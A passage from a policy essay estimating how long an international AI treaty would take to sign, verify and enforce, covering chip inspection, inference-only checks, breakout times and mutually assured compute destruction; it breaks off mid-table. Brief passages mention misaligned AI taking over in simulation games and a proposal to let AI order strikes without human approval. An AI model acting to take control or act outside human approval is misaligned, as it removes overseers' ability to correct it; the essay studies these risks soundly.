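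Private ownership is a bigger worry. Most AI chips belong to companies, and a government needs legal powers to let foreign inspectors into a company's buildings. Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent the American law that applied the Chemical Weapons Convention to private firms. It is a good precedent for the powers, but the process was slow. Congress passed the law in 1998, the year after the convention entered into force, and international inspectors did not visit a commercial chemical plant in the United States until 2000. V was therefore about three years for commercial plants in one of the convention's most important parties. A legislature that feared a catastrophe would surely move faster, and it could pass the law together with the vote on ratification. If it left the law until later, the 120 days could easily run out before inspectors had any right to enter.

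If the technical body lacks the tools to tell what a group of chips is doing, the draft requires the owner to power them down and inspectors to confirm that they stay off. Factories have to stop making AI chips until someone can monitor them. An idle data centre is much easier to verify than a busy one, so this rule makes a timetable of days and months plausible. It would also be expensive. Governments that expected to lose their AI services for a year or more might refuse to sign until better tools existed, and the time saved in V would then be added to A.

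Delaying the treaty also makes the low-technology route slower. By the historical estimate that Scher and colleagues use, better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given level of AI capability by a factor of three each year, and the smallest cluster worth watching shrinks at the same rate. After two years, it would be a ninth of the size. On the draft's schedule, finding clusters a tenth of the size takes about ten times as long, so a treaty that entered into force two years later would need around 100 days to give the assurance that an earlier one could have given in ten. This calculation is rough, and the draft's ban on research into better algorithms would slow the decline in cluster size once it took effect.

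### The high-technology route

The alternative is to let data centres keep running and check what they do. For instance, a party might want to confirm that a rival's data centre is only running AI models that both sides have approved and is not training new ones. It would have to do this without learning the rival's commercial and military secrets. D takes the longest on this route, and published estimates of how long vary a lot.

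Scher and Thiergart found that most of the verification methods they reviewed needed years of research before they would be ready. The most promising exception was a secure processor that technicians could attach to existing chips. They thought one version could probably be designed and tested in less than two years, after which it would still have to be installed. Their estimates assume strong political will and an opponent with the resources of a state.

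MIRI's 2025 draft relies on an earlier estimate by Onni Aarne and colleagues of how long it would take to develop on-chip security features good enough to deter a capable state that would face serious consequences if caught. They estimated two to five years, although weaker versions might be ready within months. They thought that replacing the world's chips with new ones might then take four years. Scher and colleagues hope that technicians could refit existing chips in one to two years, provided governments already know where they are. Development and installation together would take three to seven years with refitted chips and six to nine years with new ones.

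*Verification for International AI Governance*, a report by Harack, Trager and colleagues at Oxford's Martin AI Governance Initiative, examines which kinds of agreement governments could verify today and which they could verify after five years of serious effort. It concludes that governments cannot yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but could after those five years. The researchers chose five years as the point to assess, so the tools might be ready sooner, and elsewhere they write of "a few years". They also deliberately made the problem hard by assuming that developers can spread training over many small sites, that algorithms improve quickly, and that the rules may have to cover secret military and intelligence work. A treaty that left out the most sensitive uses could be verifiable sooner.

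The shortest estimate comes from AI 2040, the AI Futures Project's scenario of a negotiated slowdown. The United States and China find nearly all existing chips (98.5%, by the group's own estimate) and move them to licensed data centres that the other side's auditors can visit. Monitoring technology then takes over part of the work. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* estimates that getting this technology ready would take one to two years. The blog's writer had recently recommended grants to organisations building it, so knows the work well but also has some reason to be hopeful about it.

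*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives no dates, but it indicates which verification methods could be ready first. It describes six largely separate ways of checking how a country uses thousands of AI chips over several months. One relies on security features inside the chips, and two rely on devices attached from outside, which read either the traffic between chips or physical signs such as power use. All three need substantial research before they would hold up against a determined state. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and ordinary intelligence work. Governments could start those with relatively little preparation, although nobody knows how well they would work.

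| Source | What would be ready | Time to develop | Time to install |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astral Codex Ten, on AI 2040 | Monitoring of licensed data centres | 1–2 years | Not separated |
| Scher and Thiergart | One type of secure processor for existing chips | Under 2 years | Not given |
| Scher and colleagues | Secure features on the chips | 2–5 years | 1–2 years (refitting) or 4 years (new chips) |
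| Harack and colleagues | Verifiable rules on data-centre computing | 5 years or less | Included |
| Baker and colleagues | Checks through staff and intelligence agencies | Little preparation | None |

These figures are less independent than they look, because they come from a small group of specialists estimating how long their own projects will take. Aaron Scher is an author of three of the works in the table, Aarne is an author of the Oxford report and the source of MIRI's estimate, and Miles Brundage worked on both the Oxford report and the six layers. The estimates may be too short, since engineering projects tend to run late. They could also be too long for a real emergency, since none of these people has seen how much a frightened superpower would spend on the problem.

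All the figures are measured from the start of a serious effort, so each year of delay in starting pushes verification back by a year. When MIRI's staff returned to Aarne's estimate more than a year after its publication, they saw no significant progress and concluded that the work would still take two to five years.

The Oxford report and Scher and Thiergart reach different conclusions mainly because they differ about access. Harack and colleagues, in the Oxford report, look for methods that would work between states that insist on keeping their secrets, and they call rules on data-centre computing unverifiable today. Scher and Thiergart consider many AI agreements verifiable even if governments need them very soon. They argue that physical inspection can often replace technology that doesn't exist yet, if governments allow it. Both can be right, in which case the length of V depends less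 on engineering than on how much the parties will let each other see. With generous access, it could be a few months after entry into force. If governments accept only devices that protect their secrets, two years from the start of serious work looks optimistic and five looks reasonable.

Harack and colleagues judge that states could already verify a treaty to pool AI resources in a common project, because members of such a project normally see how it uses their contributions. They would learn little about what other members were doing outside the project, so verifying a limit on national AI programmes would still require the other tools.

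### How ready the tools were in late 2026

By late 2026 the field had prototypes, funders and regular meetings, but no tested system that a government could order. Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* describes a workshop where about 40 people spent several days drawing up roadmaps for verifying AI treaties. Cankaya calls it the first of its kind and says the work of building a field is just beginning. In May 2026 a one-day workshop on trustworthy evidence about AI systems drew more than 100 researchers and engineers, according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026). Although that is a healthy number for a young specialty, it is very small for a technology that might have to work in every large data centre in the world.

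Basic pieces were also still missing. In their summary of an interview about AI 2040's plan, Rodriguez and Cox say that people with hardware skills should now build and test verification devices, kits for converting data centres to run only existing models, and tools for private auditing. They add that companies should be setting up divisions for this work, which suggests that few had done so.

If the one-to-two-year figure is right, serious work starting at the end of 2026 would produce AI 2040's monitoring technology between late 2027 and late 2028. The Oxford report's five years would end in late 2031. People-based methods and physical inspection were closer to ready because they need few inventions, but governments had not yet created the inspectorate or the rights of entry. In late 2026, job B was therefore delaying the low-technology route, and job D was delaying the high-technology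 route.

### Whether to start with inference-only checks

One way to shorten D is to verify less at first. Running a finished AI model (inference) looks different from training a new one, because training requires chips to exchange far more data. An inference-only check confirms that a data centre is running existing models and not training. Companies could keep selling AI services while the treaty stopped them from building more capable systems.

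Scher and Thiergart thought one such check was especially promising. Inspectors would limit how much data can flow in and out of each group of chips, leaving enough for text answers but too little for efficient training. They thought this would require only minor changes to existing technology, plus physical access and monitoring, and would not require inspectors to see any code. If they are right, a first version could be ready well before the two-to-five-year tools.

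A commenter on *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute* similarly argues that work should probably begin with verifying inference, since verifying training is a different problem. Until checks on training are ready, inspectors could audit new models after developers have finished them. Such audits might be good enough for a treaty that permits supervised training, but they suit a ban poorly because the dangerous model would already exist by the time of the audit.

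*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* is much less hopeful. It concludes, after about a week of research, that current prototypes of inference-only checks would probably be ineffective. A week is a short time, and the conclusion doesn't cover everything engineers might build later, but it is a reason not to assume that inference-only verification is ready for governments to use. The idea may well be the right place to start and still need a few more years of work.

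Even with better prototypes, inference-only checks would protect a treaty only as long as existing models are safe to run. When MIRI's staff wrote their draft, they said that the AI systems of August 2025 did not obviously seem capable of advancing superintelligence much through their own work. A year later, by Anthropic's estimate, Claude was leading about a quarter of the company's AI research and development. A data centre could pass an inference-only check while running such models to design better algorithms, so inspectors would also have to find out what the models were working on. Scher and colleagues say it is unclear how hard that would be, and warn that it becomes harder, and perhaps impossible, as AI improves.

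The parties could respond by approving only older models that are too weak to do useful AI research. In 2025 that would have meant giving up very little. They would have to give up more with each new generation of research-capable models, because governments and companies would have to switch off systems they had come to depend on.

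## How quickly would violations have to be detected and answered?

Once inspectors can tell that a party is cheating, the other parties still have to agree on what the evidence means and stop the violation before it succeeds. They have only as long as the violator's breakout time, so enforcement works only if

**detection time + decision time + response time < breakout time**

A treaty has to take effect in time only once, but its parties must be able to detect and answer violations within the breakout time for as long as it is in force. Breakout time can also change after the parties sign.

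### The Iran deal and its one-year target

Negotiators designed the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action of July 2015 around this sum. Under it, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. The American government estimated that before the deal, Iran could make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb in two to three months. The deal's limits on centrifuges and uranium stocks were chosen to lengthen that time to at least a year for the first ten years.

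Inspectors could visit Iran's main enrichment plant every day, so they would probably have noticed a breakout there within days. A suspicious site that Iran had not declared would have taken longer. The deal's text set a time limit for each step, from the inspectors' request for access to the return of United Nations sanctions:

| Step | Time limit | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Iran and the inspectors try to agree on access | 14 days | 14 days |
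| A commission of the deal's members rules on access | 7 days | 21 days |
| Iran carries out the ruling | 3 days | 24 days |
| The commission considers a complaint of violation | 15 days | 39 days |
| Foreign ministers, an advisory board or both review it | 15 days | 54 days |
| The commission considers the board's opinion | 5 days | 59 days |
| The UN Security Council votes, or sanctions return | 30 days | 89 days |

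The steps with deadlines add up to about a quarter of the year. The other nine months had to cover everything else, such as noticing the site, asking Iran to explain it and waiting for sanctions to have an effect. Sanctions work slowly. The Security Council first imposed them on Iran in December 2006, more than eight years before the deal. Against a government determined to build a bomb, those nine months would mostly have given other countries time to threaten or use force.

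The voting rules made it hard for Iran's friends to cause delay. Five of the commission's eight members could order access, so Iran, Russia and China could not block it together. In the Security Council, the vote was on whether to keep the sanctions relief, so any permanent member could use its veto to bring sanctions back but not to prevent their return.

The United States left the deal in May 2018, although inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. Astral Codex Ten says the deal "barely made it two years". That is about right counting from January 2016, when the limits and the sanctions relief took effect. Iran began to exceed the limits openly in mid-2019. Britain, France and Germany started the dispute procedure in January 2020 but did not take their complaint to the Security Council. When the United States tried to restore the sanctions itself that August,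 most of the Council's members said it had given up the right by leaving.

By 2024, American officials were putting Iran's breakout time at one or two weeks. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. The three European governments notified the Council on 28 August 2025, and the sanctions returned 30 days later, as the text required. By then Iran had been openly over the limits for six years. The Europeans had reasons to wait, since Iran was reacting to the American withdrawal and they still hoped to save the deal. The deadlines could speed up the response only after governments chose to start the procedure.

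### Why breakout time shrinks for AI

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country and a follower whose AI is six months behind. If the leader stops and the follower secretly continues, the follower needs 12 months to catch up. It takes longer than six months because the follower gets most of its early progress from the leader's ideas, and it has fewer of those left to use as it closes the gap.

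If both countries instead keep to a pause but go on building data centres, a follower that starts cheating after two years would need only 5.74 months to cross the gap in ability. The gap would be the same as before, but the follower would have far more chips. In Gan's main example, the agreement stops being worth its monitoring costs once this time falls below 6.89 months, which happens 18.9 months into the pause. Halving the monitoring costs would delay that point to 31.8 months, and doubling them would rule out an agreement from the start. A follower with as many chips as the leader would need just 4.4 months if it started cheating on the first day. Gan calls these numbers illustrative, and they depend on assumptions about how much each government values winning.

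Breakout time also shrinks as permitted AI gets closer to the forbidden level. In Gan's model, a leading country working at full speed takes 18 months to go from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. AI speeds up the research along the way, so the second half of that distance takes about three months. The last column of the table extends Gan's equations to a leader that breaks a pause after two years.

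| Where the pause holds AI | Breakout time at the start | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| AI automates machine-learning engineering | 18 months | 6.5 months |
| Halfway to surpassing human scientists | 3 months | A little over 3 weeks |

A treaty that stops AI at the halfway point leaves much less time to catch a violator than one that stops it at the start. This matters for AI 2040, the AI Futures Project's plan for a slowdown, because the plan allows AI to reach the level of top human experts before the long pause begins.

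Kokotajlo, one of the plan's writers, roughly estimated in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* that if companies were one year from superintelligence when the deal began in 2029, they might be only a month away by 2033, because they would have so many more chips. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* puts the 2033 figure at about two weeks. In AI 2040, the world's computing power grows about 100-fold by 2033 and 100-fold again by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an uncontrolled burst of AI progress about five times as fast, so a year's progress would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

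Kokotajlo and Forethought differ mainly in how much they expect extra chips to help. Gan assumes that research speed rises with the square root of computing power, so 100 times as many chips would make research ten times as fast. A year's progress would then take about five weeks, close to Kokotajlo's month, and by 2040 it would take under four days. Even the slower estimate leaves little time for diplomacy.

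Better algorithms have a similar effect. At the historical rate of a threefold improvement each year, a forbidden training run that would take a year on a given group of chips would take four months if it started a year later, and about six weeks if it started two years later. AI 2040 proposes that companies publish their research and governments decide which techniques are too dangerous to use. Banning those techniques may not prevent the speedup, because, as Forethought points out, a violator could start using all of them almost at once.

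### Fitting the steps into weeks

The Iran deal's 89 days would fit easily into Gan's initial 12 months and would take up half of the 5.74 months left after two years. But they are about three times as long as a one-month breakout and about six times as long as a two-week one. MIRI's draft agreement is much faster, allowing five days for an explanation and 24 hours to open a suspected site. Those six days would still take up about two-fifths of a two-week breakout, not counting any decision time between the two steps.

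Detection would have to be nearly continuous. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that monthly visits by government auditors could leave a company free to race ahead until the next visit. AI 2040 instead proposes publishing logs from research data centres as the work happens, so that rival companies and governments could all check them for problems. This is probably as fast as detection can get at declared sites, provided the logs have not been falsified and someone recognises the dangerous work in them.

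Some responses would also take too long. One country might answer a violation by restarting its own AI programme, as in Gan's model. It could do so quickly with data centres it already had, but it might need to build new ones, and the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months (Finke, 2026). *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke's paper, therefore recommends a four-month notice period for withdrawal, so that if a state outside the agreement started to build, members could leave in time to stay ahead of it. Four months would be too long if the rival already had full data centres and a breakout time of a month.

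### Hidden projects

Breakout takes much longer for a hidden project because it would have few chips. AI 2040's forecasters expect inspectors to miss 1.5% of chips. According to Astral Codex Ten, they calculate that a government would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage if it used those chips to build the most dangerous military AI it could. Kokotajlo puts the hidden share at about 1% and says a project of that size would pose little threat for a couple of years but could do a great deal over decades.

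The estimate of more than a decade is plausible under the plan's own assumptions. If an open project could reach superintelligence in one year, a hidden one with 1.5% as many chips would take about eight years under Gan's square-root rule. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold difference in chips changes the speed fivefold, in which case the hidden project would take about 19 years.

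Leaked algorithms could greatly shorten a hidden project's breakout time. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year and the project got them all, its 1.5% of compute would be worth as much after four years as the full 100% was at the start. AI 2040 tries to avoid this by relying mainly on more chips for progress and holding back new algorithms. Allowing more chips therefore helps lengthen breakout for hidden projects, but it shortens breakout for open ones.

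Kokotajlo responds to the claim that a hidden project could succeed much sooner. He argues that if a tiny share of the world's chips could produce superintelligence in two years, the largest companies could do it in a few months, so the world without a deal would be even more dangerous than it looks. This is a good argument for wanting a deal, but it doesn't show that the deal could be enforced, and if AI progress needs few chips, both the race and the treaty could fail.

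Governments would also be starting with many chips they cannot account for. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, which would be 1.5% of a world stock of 30 million. Smuggled chips are not necessarily part of a secret state project, and the same number becomes a smaller share as the world's stock grows. But Kokotajlo worries that the Chinese government may not know where they are. It could then be unable to prove its innocence even if it wanted to, and the United States would have to decide whether to treat the missing chips as a violation.

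### Destroying each other's computing sites

According to Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, the AI Futures Project estimates a roughly 48% chance that its own deal would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. If the risk were the same every year, it would be about 6% a year, and the chance of failure by 2033 would be nearly a quarter. For comparison, Astral Codex Ten notes that the START treaties on long-range nuclear weapons held for a few decades before tensions over Ukraine led to their suspension in 2023.

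AI 2040 proposes making new computing power easy to destroy, an arrangement it calls "mutually assured compute destruction". The United States and China would each build their new data centres where the other could seize or wreck them, such as in third countries. Their chips would also need regular codes from the rival to keep working. If the deal broke down, both countries would lose the computing power they had built since it began, and breakout time would return to roughly what it was before the deal.

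Kokotajlo wants destruction to be too expensive to use in a tariff dispute, but available if a rival is about to gain overwhelming power. He also wants it to be relatively bloodless, because missiles aimed at data centres near Washington could start a world war.

### When leaders see the evidence and do nothing

Forethought's essay accepts much of the plan but doubts that leaders would carry out the threat. Fear of retaliation deters countries from launching a nuclear attack, and here the same fear would deter them from punishing a violation. If the United States broke the deal and China destroyed American data centres, China would lose its own in return. To stop the Americans from rebuilding, China would also have to destroy their chip factories and robots, and it would then lose its own. By then these could make up most of both countries' physical economies.

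Carrying out the threat might not improve China's position. The United States could keep the AI models and algorithms it had already gained, and it would have far more of the older chips that the threat did not cover. Forethought calculates that mutual destruction of chips would cut China's computing power from about half of America's to a tenth. If leaders spent a few days weighing all this, the breakout might be over. The essay suggests letting highly reliable AI systems order the destruction without human approval, which would save those days but mean trusting AI with a decision to attack.

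Kokotajlo agrees that leaders might be "too chicken" to act, but says they would hold back only if they thought the danger was fairly low. Even then, the world would have gained several years to study AI safety and understand what companies were doing, which he considers a large improvement on an uncontrolled race. But he worries most that regulators will misjudge the danger and approve something very dangerous.

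That concession weakens the reply, because leaders' fear is a useful safeguard only if it matches the real risk. The fear would also have to develop within weeks or days. The European governments took six years to act on a violation they could see, although they faced a less immediate threat than a rival's superintelligence. In about 100 of Kokotajlo's own simulation games, players acting as presidents often left AI development unchecked, then suddenly reversed course after an incident, usually too late. Most of those games began without a deal, and the ten or so that began with one went much better. In roughly two of these, however, a new administration removed the limits and misaligned AI took over.

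### Rules for deciding what counts as a violation

To decide faster, the parties would have to settle more in advance. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes a regime in which they have already agreed on what counts as a significant breach and what the consequences would be. They would also have to agree on how much doubt to tolerate. Daley notes that in the test-ban talks, the number of inspections each side proposed did not come from a technical expert but was a political judgement about how much uncertainty to accept.

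*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical essay, argues that the plan has almost no procedures of this kind. In one of the plan's examples, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on AI that keeps learning after its release. Chinese regulators think it is safe, but American regulators want to ban it. The American president phones Xi Jinping, they bargain and threaten, and Xi agrees to a ban if the United States adopts one too. The essay objects that agreements are normally meant to replace such contests with rules, and that neither government would put much of its economy at its rival's mercy without knowing how they would settle disputes short of destruction.

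One of the plan's writers at the AI Futures Project replied in the comments that the group had debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better design. The group thinks even openness plus the threat of destruction would be better than the present situation. The critic answered that the missing rules would make governments less likely to sign, and that a country whose economy depended less on AI might trigger the destruction to weaken its rival. The critic also argued that the evidence would be much less clear than in a nuclear crisis, where radar can detect missiles in flight. In an AI crisis, governments might have to rely on a panel of experts who disagree.

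The critic seems right about adoption. The writer's reply compares a world with the proposed deal to one without it, but governments would first have to accept the deal. The Iran deal offers only part of a solution, because its majority vote on access cannot work between two parties, and any third country with the deciding vote would probably be unacceptable to one of them.

Its reversed veto would be easier to copy. AI 2040's chips already work similarly, stopping unless the rival keeps sending codes. Either country could enforce the deal within hours, without the other's consent. Friedman's warning about vulnerable computing sites applies, since a false alarm could lead one side to strike before it lost its own sites. The parties could reduce that danger by agreeing on what evidence justifies withholding the codes and how long the accused has to answer, but each day allowed for an answer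 would use up a day of the breakout time.

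## Which treaty stages fit inside which takeoff lengths?

If governments become alarmed only when takeoff begins, a one-year takeoff would leave time for leaders to announce a deal and probably for little else. Ten years would be enough for a treaty that inspectors can verify. Three years is the difficult case because the result depends on how fast diplomats work, exactly when they start, and how much of the verification system engineers build during the talks.

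### Five stages against four lengths

The table assumes that governments become alarmed on the first day of takeoff, that the United States and China then negotiate seriously, that nobody slows AI down in the meantime, and that the point of no return comes on the last day. "Likely" means a better than even chance of finishing the stage in time, "unlikely" means less than one in ten, and "possible" covers everything in between. The marks are rough judgements based on past treaties and estimates of how long verification tools would take.

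| Stage | A few months | One year | Three years | Ten years or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement in principle | Possible: alarmed leaders can announce terms within weeks | Possible: past rivals usually needed longer | Likely: three of five past cases took under two years | Likely: all five took under five years |
| Signature | Unlikely: the quickest of nine treaties took nine months | Unlikely: the two that took under a year built on earlier treaties | Possible: about 25% on Guest's figures | Likely: about 98% on Guest's figures |
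| Entry into force | Unlikely: there would be no text to ratify | Unlikely: even quick ratifications took two to six months | Possible: if governments sign about six months before the end | Likely: unless one country can block it |
| Working verification | Unlikely: inspectors might reach a few large sites | Unlikely: INF inspections began seven months after signature | Possible: with inspectors and idle data centres | Likely: if engineers start at once |
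| Enforcement | Unlikely: there would be no binding rules to enforce | Unlikely: for the same reason | Unlikely: breakout time could be down to weeks | Possible: it would have to keep working as chips accumulate |

Agreement in principle is the only stage that negotiators would have a reasonable chance of reaching in the two shorter takeoffs. Even reaching that stage in time would be fast by past standards. New START's negotiators reached it two months after talks began, but the NPT and SALT I took about a year and a half, and INF and START I took more than four years.

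Leaders can agree quickly when little is at stake, as two events in 2026 show. In September the United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed to always involve humans in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). That agreement in principle covers one narrow subject and does not limit what companies can build. The commitment in the table's first row, to stop building the most capable systems, would require both countries to give up far more.

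AI 2040, the slowdown plan from the AI Futures Project, relies heavily on this first stage. In the scenario, the 2029 deal comes "only in the nick of time", and without it superintelligence would arrive in 2030. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* sets out an unusual order in which countries first declare their computing sites and pause new training runs, then settle the lasting rules in long negotiations. This order suits a short takeoff because leaders begin with the stage they are most likely to finish. But the pause would need checking from the start, and Friedman points out that, by the plan's own assessment, core work on physical inspection and large-scale monitoring either has not started or is not on track.

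Most of the years before signature would be spent bargaining over the treaty's drawbacks. Drafting is unlikely to take long, since a complete draft already exists. Scher and colleagues, who wrote it, admit that the United States would give up its technological lead, that verification could leak sensitive information, and that the treaty would impose costs on industry and financial markets.

The middle of the verification row depends on which kind of verification the parties accept. If data centres stay switched off, the physical inspections that Scher and Thiergart describe could be enough, and could be working within three years. Devices that check a running data centre without revealing its owner's secrets would probably take longer than that.

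Enforcement rates lower than verification because a violator would have little work left to do if the treaty took effect late in takeoff. A ten-year takeoff gives the parties time to practise their procedures, but breakout time would keep shrinking, so a response that was fast enough in year five could be too slow in year nine.

### The chance of signature in time

The 25% and 98% in the table come from Guest's forecast of four years from alarm to signature, with a 90% interval of two to eight years. Guest treated the time as roughly lognormal, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve. Taking half the median time or less is then as likely as taking twice the median or more, which fits an interval of two to eight years around a median of four.

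A bell curve has 90% of its area within 1.645 standard deviations of the middle. The standard deviation of the logarithm is therefore ln(2) ÷ 1.645, or 0.421. The chance of signature within t years is

**Φ(ln(t/4) ÷ 0.421)**

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. For three years, ln(3/4) is −0.288, which divided by 0.421 gives −0.68, and about 25% of the curve lies below that point.

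The last two columns of the next table also account for a verification system that takes a year to build, with work starting only after signature, and for Guest's 40% chance that serious negotiations happen at all.

| Time from alarm | Signature | Signature and one more year for verification | Signature, multiplied by 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.05% | 0% | 0.02% |
| 2 years | 5% | 0.05% | 2% |
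| 3 years | 25% | 5% | 10% |
| 4 years | 50% | 25% | 20% |
| 5 years | 70% | 50% | 28% |
| 10 years | 98% | 97% | 39% |

In a three-year takeoff, the chance of finishing both the treaty and its verification system is about 25% if engineers build the system during the talks and have it ready by signature, but 5% if that work is left until after signature. The chance is 19% if three months of work remain at signature and 13% if six months remain. Few other choices open to governments make so much difference, and governments can start the engineering before the other side agrees to anything.

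In the ten-year row, time is barely a constraint, but the chance of a signed agreement is still only 39%, mostly because rivals might not negotiate seriously. A longer takeoff can't fix that directly, although it would give governments more chances to change their minds.

Three years is only the middle of Davidson's range of takeoff lengths. Averaging the chance of a signature across the whole distribution gives about 43%, if the two forecasts are independent. This is higher than 25% because very long takeoffs nearly always leave enough time, while the chance for very short ones can't fall below zero. Davidson's runs with lower compute needs have shorter takeoffs, which reduce the average to about 22%. Multiplying the two averages by Guest's 40% gives about 17% and 9%. The forecasts may not be independent, since a fast takeoff might frighten governments into moving faster, or might be nearly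 over before they noticed it.

All of these figures illustrate what one forecaster's judgement implies and don't measure how governments behave. The 0.05% for one year is the least reliable. Guest's interval implies only that 5% of cases would finish within two years, and how few of those would finish within one depends entirely on the shape of the curve. New START and the Montreal Protocol each took less than a year, and although both had a head start, they make odds of 2,000 to 1 against look far too confident. One or two per cent seems more sensible, which would still be "unlikely" in the one-year column of the first table.

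### When the clock starts

So far we have assumed that the alarm comes on the first day of takeoff, but it could easily come earlier or later. The next table shows the chance that a treaty is signed before takeoff ends for three starting points, with the shortest takeoff set at four months.

| Takeoff length | Alarm two years before takeoff | Alarm at the start | Alarm halfway through |
|---|---|---|---|
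| Four months | 10% | Under 0.01% | Under 0.01% |
| One year | 25% | 0.05% | Under 0.01% |
| Three years | 70% | 25% | 1% |
| Ten years | Over 99% | 98% | 70% |

When the warning comes matters about as much as how long takeoff lasts. Diplomats with two years' warning of a four-month takeoff would have a better chance of reaching an agreement than diplomats who start halfway through a three-year takeoff. For takeoffs of a year or less, almost all the useful negotiating time comes before takeoff begins. Ten years is the only takeoff length in the table at which governments could wait until halfway through and still expect to sign an agreement.

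The percentages are just as sensitive to the deadline for signing. With an alarm at the start of a three-year takeoff, countries sign a treaty in time in 25% of cases if humans keep control until the end, and in 13% if they lose it six months earlier.

The two governments may also become alarmed at different times. Guest was about 70% confident that Chinese officials would become alarmed within a year after American officials did. A one-year lag would use up all of a one-year takeoff, and in a three-year takeoff it would cut the chance of signature to 5% if the four years started only once both governments were worried. But Guest thought alarm in one country might be enough, because a frightened government could offer its rival concessions on other subjects in return for joining. That would avoid the wait but give the unworried government a strong bargaining position.

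A government could use a milestone in AI ability as its trigger for treaty talks, but a late milestone would leave very little time. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* quotes a passage saying that, in AI 2040's default scenario, only two months pass between AI that outperforms top human experts and superintelligence. A government that waited for the first of these would have about as long as New START's negotiators needed just to agree on the main terms.

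Guest starts the clock when extreme measures become possible, and that did not seem to have happened by late 2026. At the November summit in Shenzhen, Trump opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on its security risks, as EconoTimes reported in *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The Chinese foreign ministry's account of the meeting described no specific safety mechanism. Leaders talk about the risks much more than they did in 2023, but they still seem far from ready to close data centres over them.

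Takeoff may have already started, at least inside one company. An alarm in December 2026 would have about a 0.1% chance of leading to a signed treaty in time if takeoff finishes around the end of 2027, as the forecasts in Lifland and colleagues imply, and a 50% chance if it finishes around the end of 2030, as Davidson's median implies. Mowshowitz reports that Paul Christiano, whose warning of an AI takeover would leave even less time, calls for a pause until alignment and security are in a much better state. A pause would be more realistic than a treaty on that schedule.

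Thomas Larsen, one of AI 2040's writers, described the plan to Axios in *First look* (2026) as spreading development over "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year". In his view, the one-year column is the default, and governments would have to act to reach the ten-year column. Someone who shares that view cannot rely on the ten-year odds of completing a treaty, because governments would first need an agreement to make takeoff last ten years.

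### The 2023 study that found enough time

Guest's work left this question open, and the main published attempt to answer it is a 2023 follow-up. The follow-up estimates at least a 40% chance that there would be enough time to implement Guest's proposed agreement before it stopped being useful. This estimate is separate from Guest's 40% figure.

| Step | The follow-up's estimate |
|---|---|
| Alarm among officials | 44% likely to be under way already in the United States in 2023, and 57% in China; otherwise 60% likely by 2026 |
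| Negotiation | Four years, taken from Guest; the author's own first guess was one to two |
| Entry into force | Within six months, with 70% confidence, also from Guest |
| Working oversight | Six to twelve months, or one to three with preparation |
| End of the agreement's usefulness | Between two years before transformative AI and one year after it |

Transformative AI here means software that could raise world economic growth from 2–3% to more than 20% a year. The author considered three ways the agreement could become useless. AI might stop needing large amounts of hardware, making chip limits pointless. A misaligned AI might take political control, probably within a year of transformative AI. Or the economy might come to depend on AI too heavily for governments to restrict it. The author thought this dependence was 60–80% likely to come first, about two years before transformative AI.

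The estimates add up to five to five and a half years from alarm to working oversight. An alarm at the end of 2026 would therefore lead to a working agreement between the end of 2031 and the middle of 2032. The study's estimated date for transformative AI was around 2045, the median in a review of forecasts, so dependence on AI would close the window around 2043, more than a decade after the agreement began working.

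If transformative AI arrives at the end of 2029 instead, the window closes at the end of 2027, and the agreement comes at least four years too late. The author's faster guess for negotiation shortens the total to between two and three and a half years, which is still at least one year too late. After an alarm at the end of 2026, the slower schedule succeeds only if transformative AI arrives at about the end of 2033 or later. If the only deadline were a takeover one year after transformative AI, the slower schedule could succeed even if transformative AI arrived as early as the end of 2030.

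The study's optimism therefore comes almost entirely from its late date for transformative AI. The author was openly sceptical of short timelines and said the conclusion needed an explanation that the study left out. The review behind the date gave a 10th percentile of 2025 and a 90th percentile after 2070. The author also had not yet accounted for Davidson's takeoff model. In effect, the study put the alarm many years before takeoff, so the length of takeoff hardly matters.

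Some forecasters would still accept the study's date, since the panel polled in spring 2026 gave slightly later dates for a comparable milestone. The study's 40% estimate would look cautious on the panel's dates but far too high on the dates that the AI Futures Project's forecasters now expect. The study also estimated a 60% chance of alarm among officials by 2026, which looks doubtful after the meeting in Shenzhen.

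### Whether frightened governments would follow the record

More basically, all these calculations could be wrong because no government has negotiated in the belief that its rival's research programme might end human control of the world within a year. If governments came to believe this, past treaty times might be little help in predicting what would happen.

The Cuban missile crisis is the best evidence for this objection. Kennedy and Khrushchev reached a settlement in thirteen days in October 1962, mostly by exchanging letters, and it didn't need ratification. The Soviet Union agreed to remove its missiles from Cuba, and the United States promised not to invade and secretly agreed to take its own missiles out of Turkey. Verification was also quick and improvised. Castro refused to admit UN inspectors, so American ships and aircraft checked the missiles as Soviet freighters carried them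 home on deck.

The next table shows how much faster governments would have to sign a treaty than Guest forecasts. It changes only the median time to signature and keeps the relative spread the same.

| Median time to signature | Within four months | Within one year | Within three years |
|---|---|---|---|
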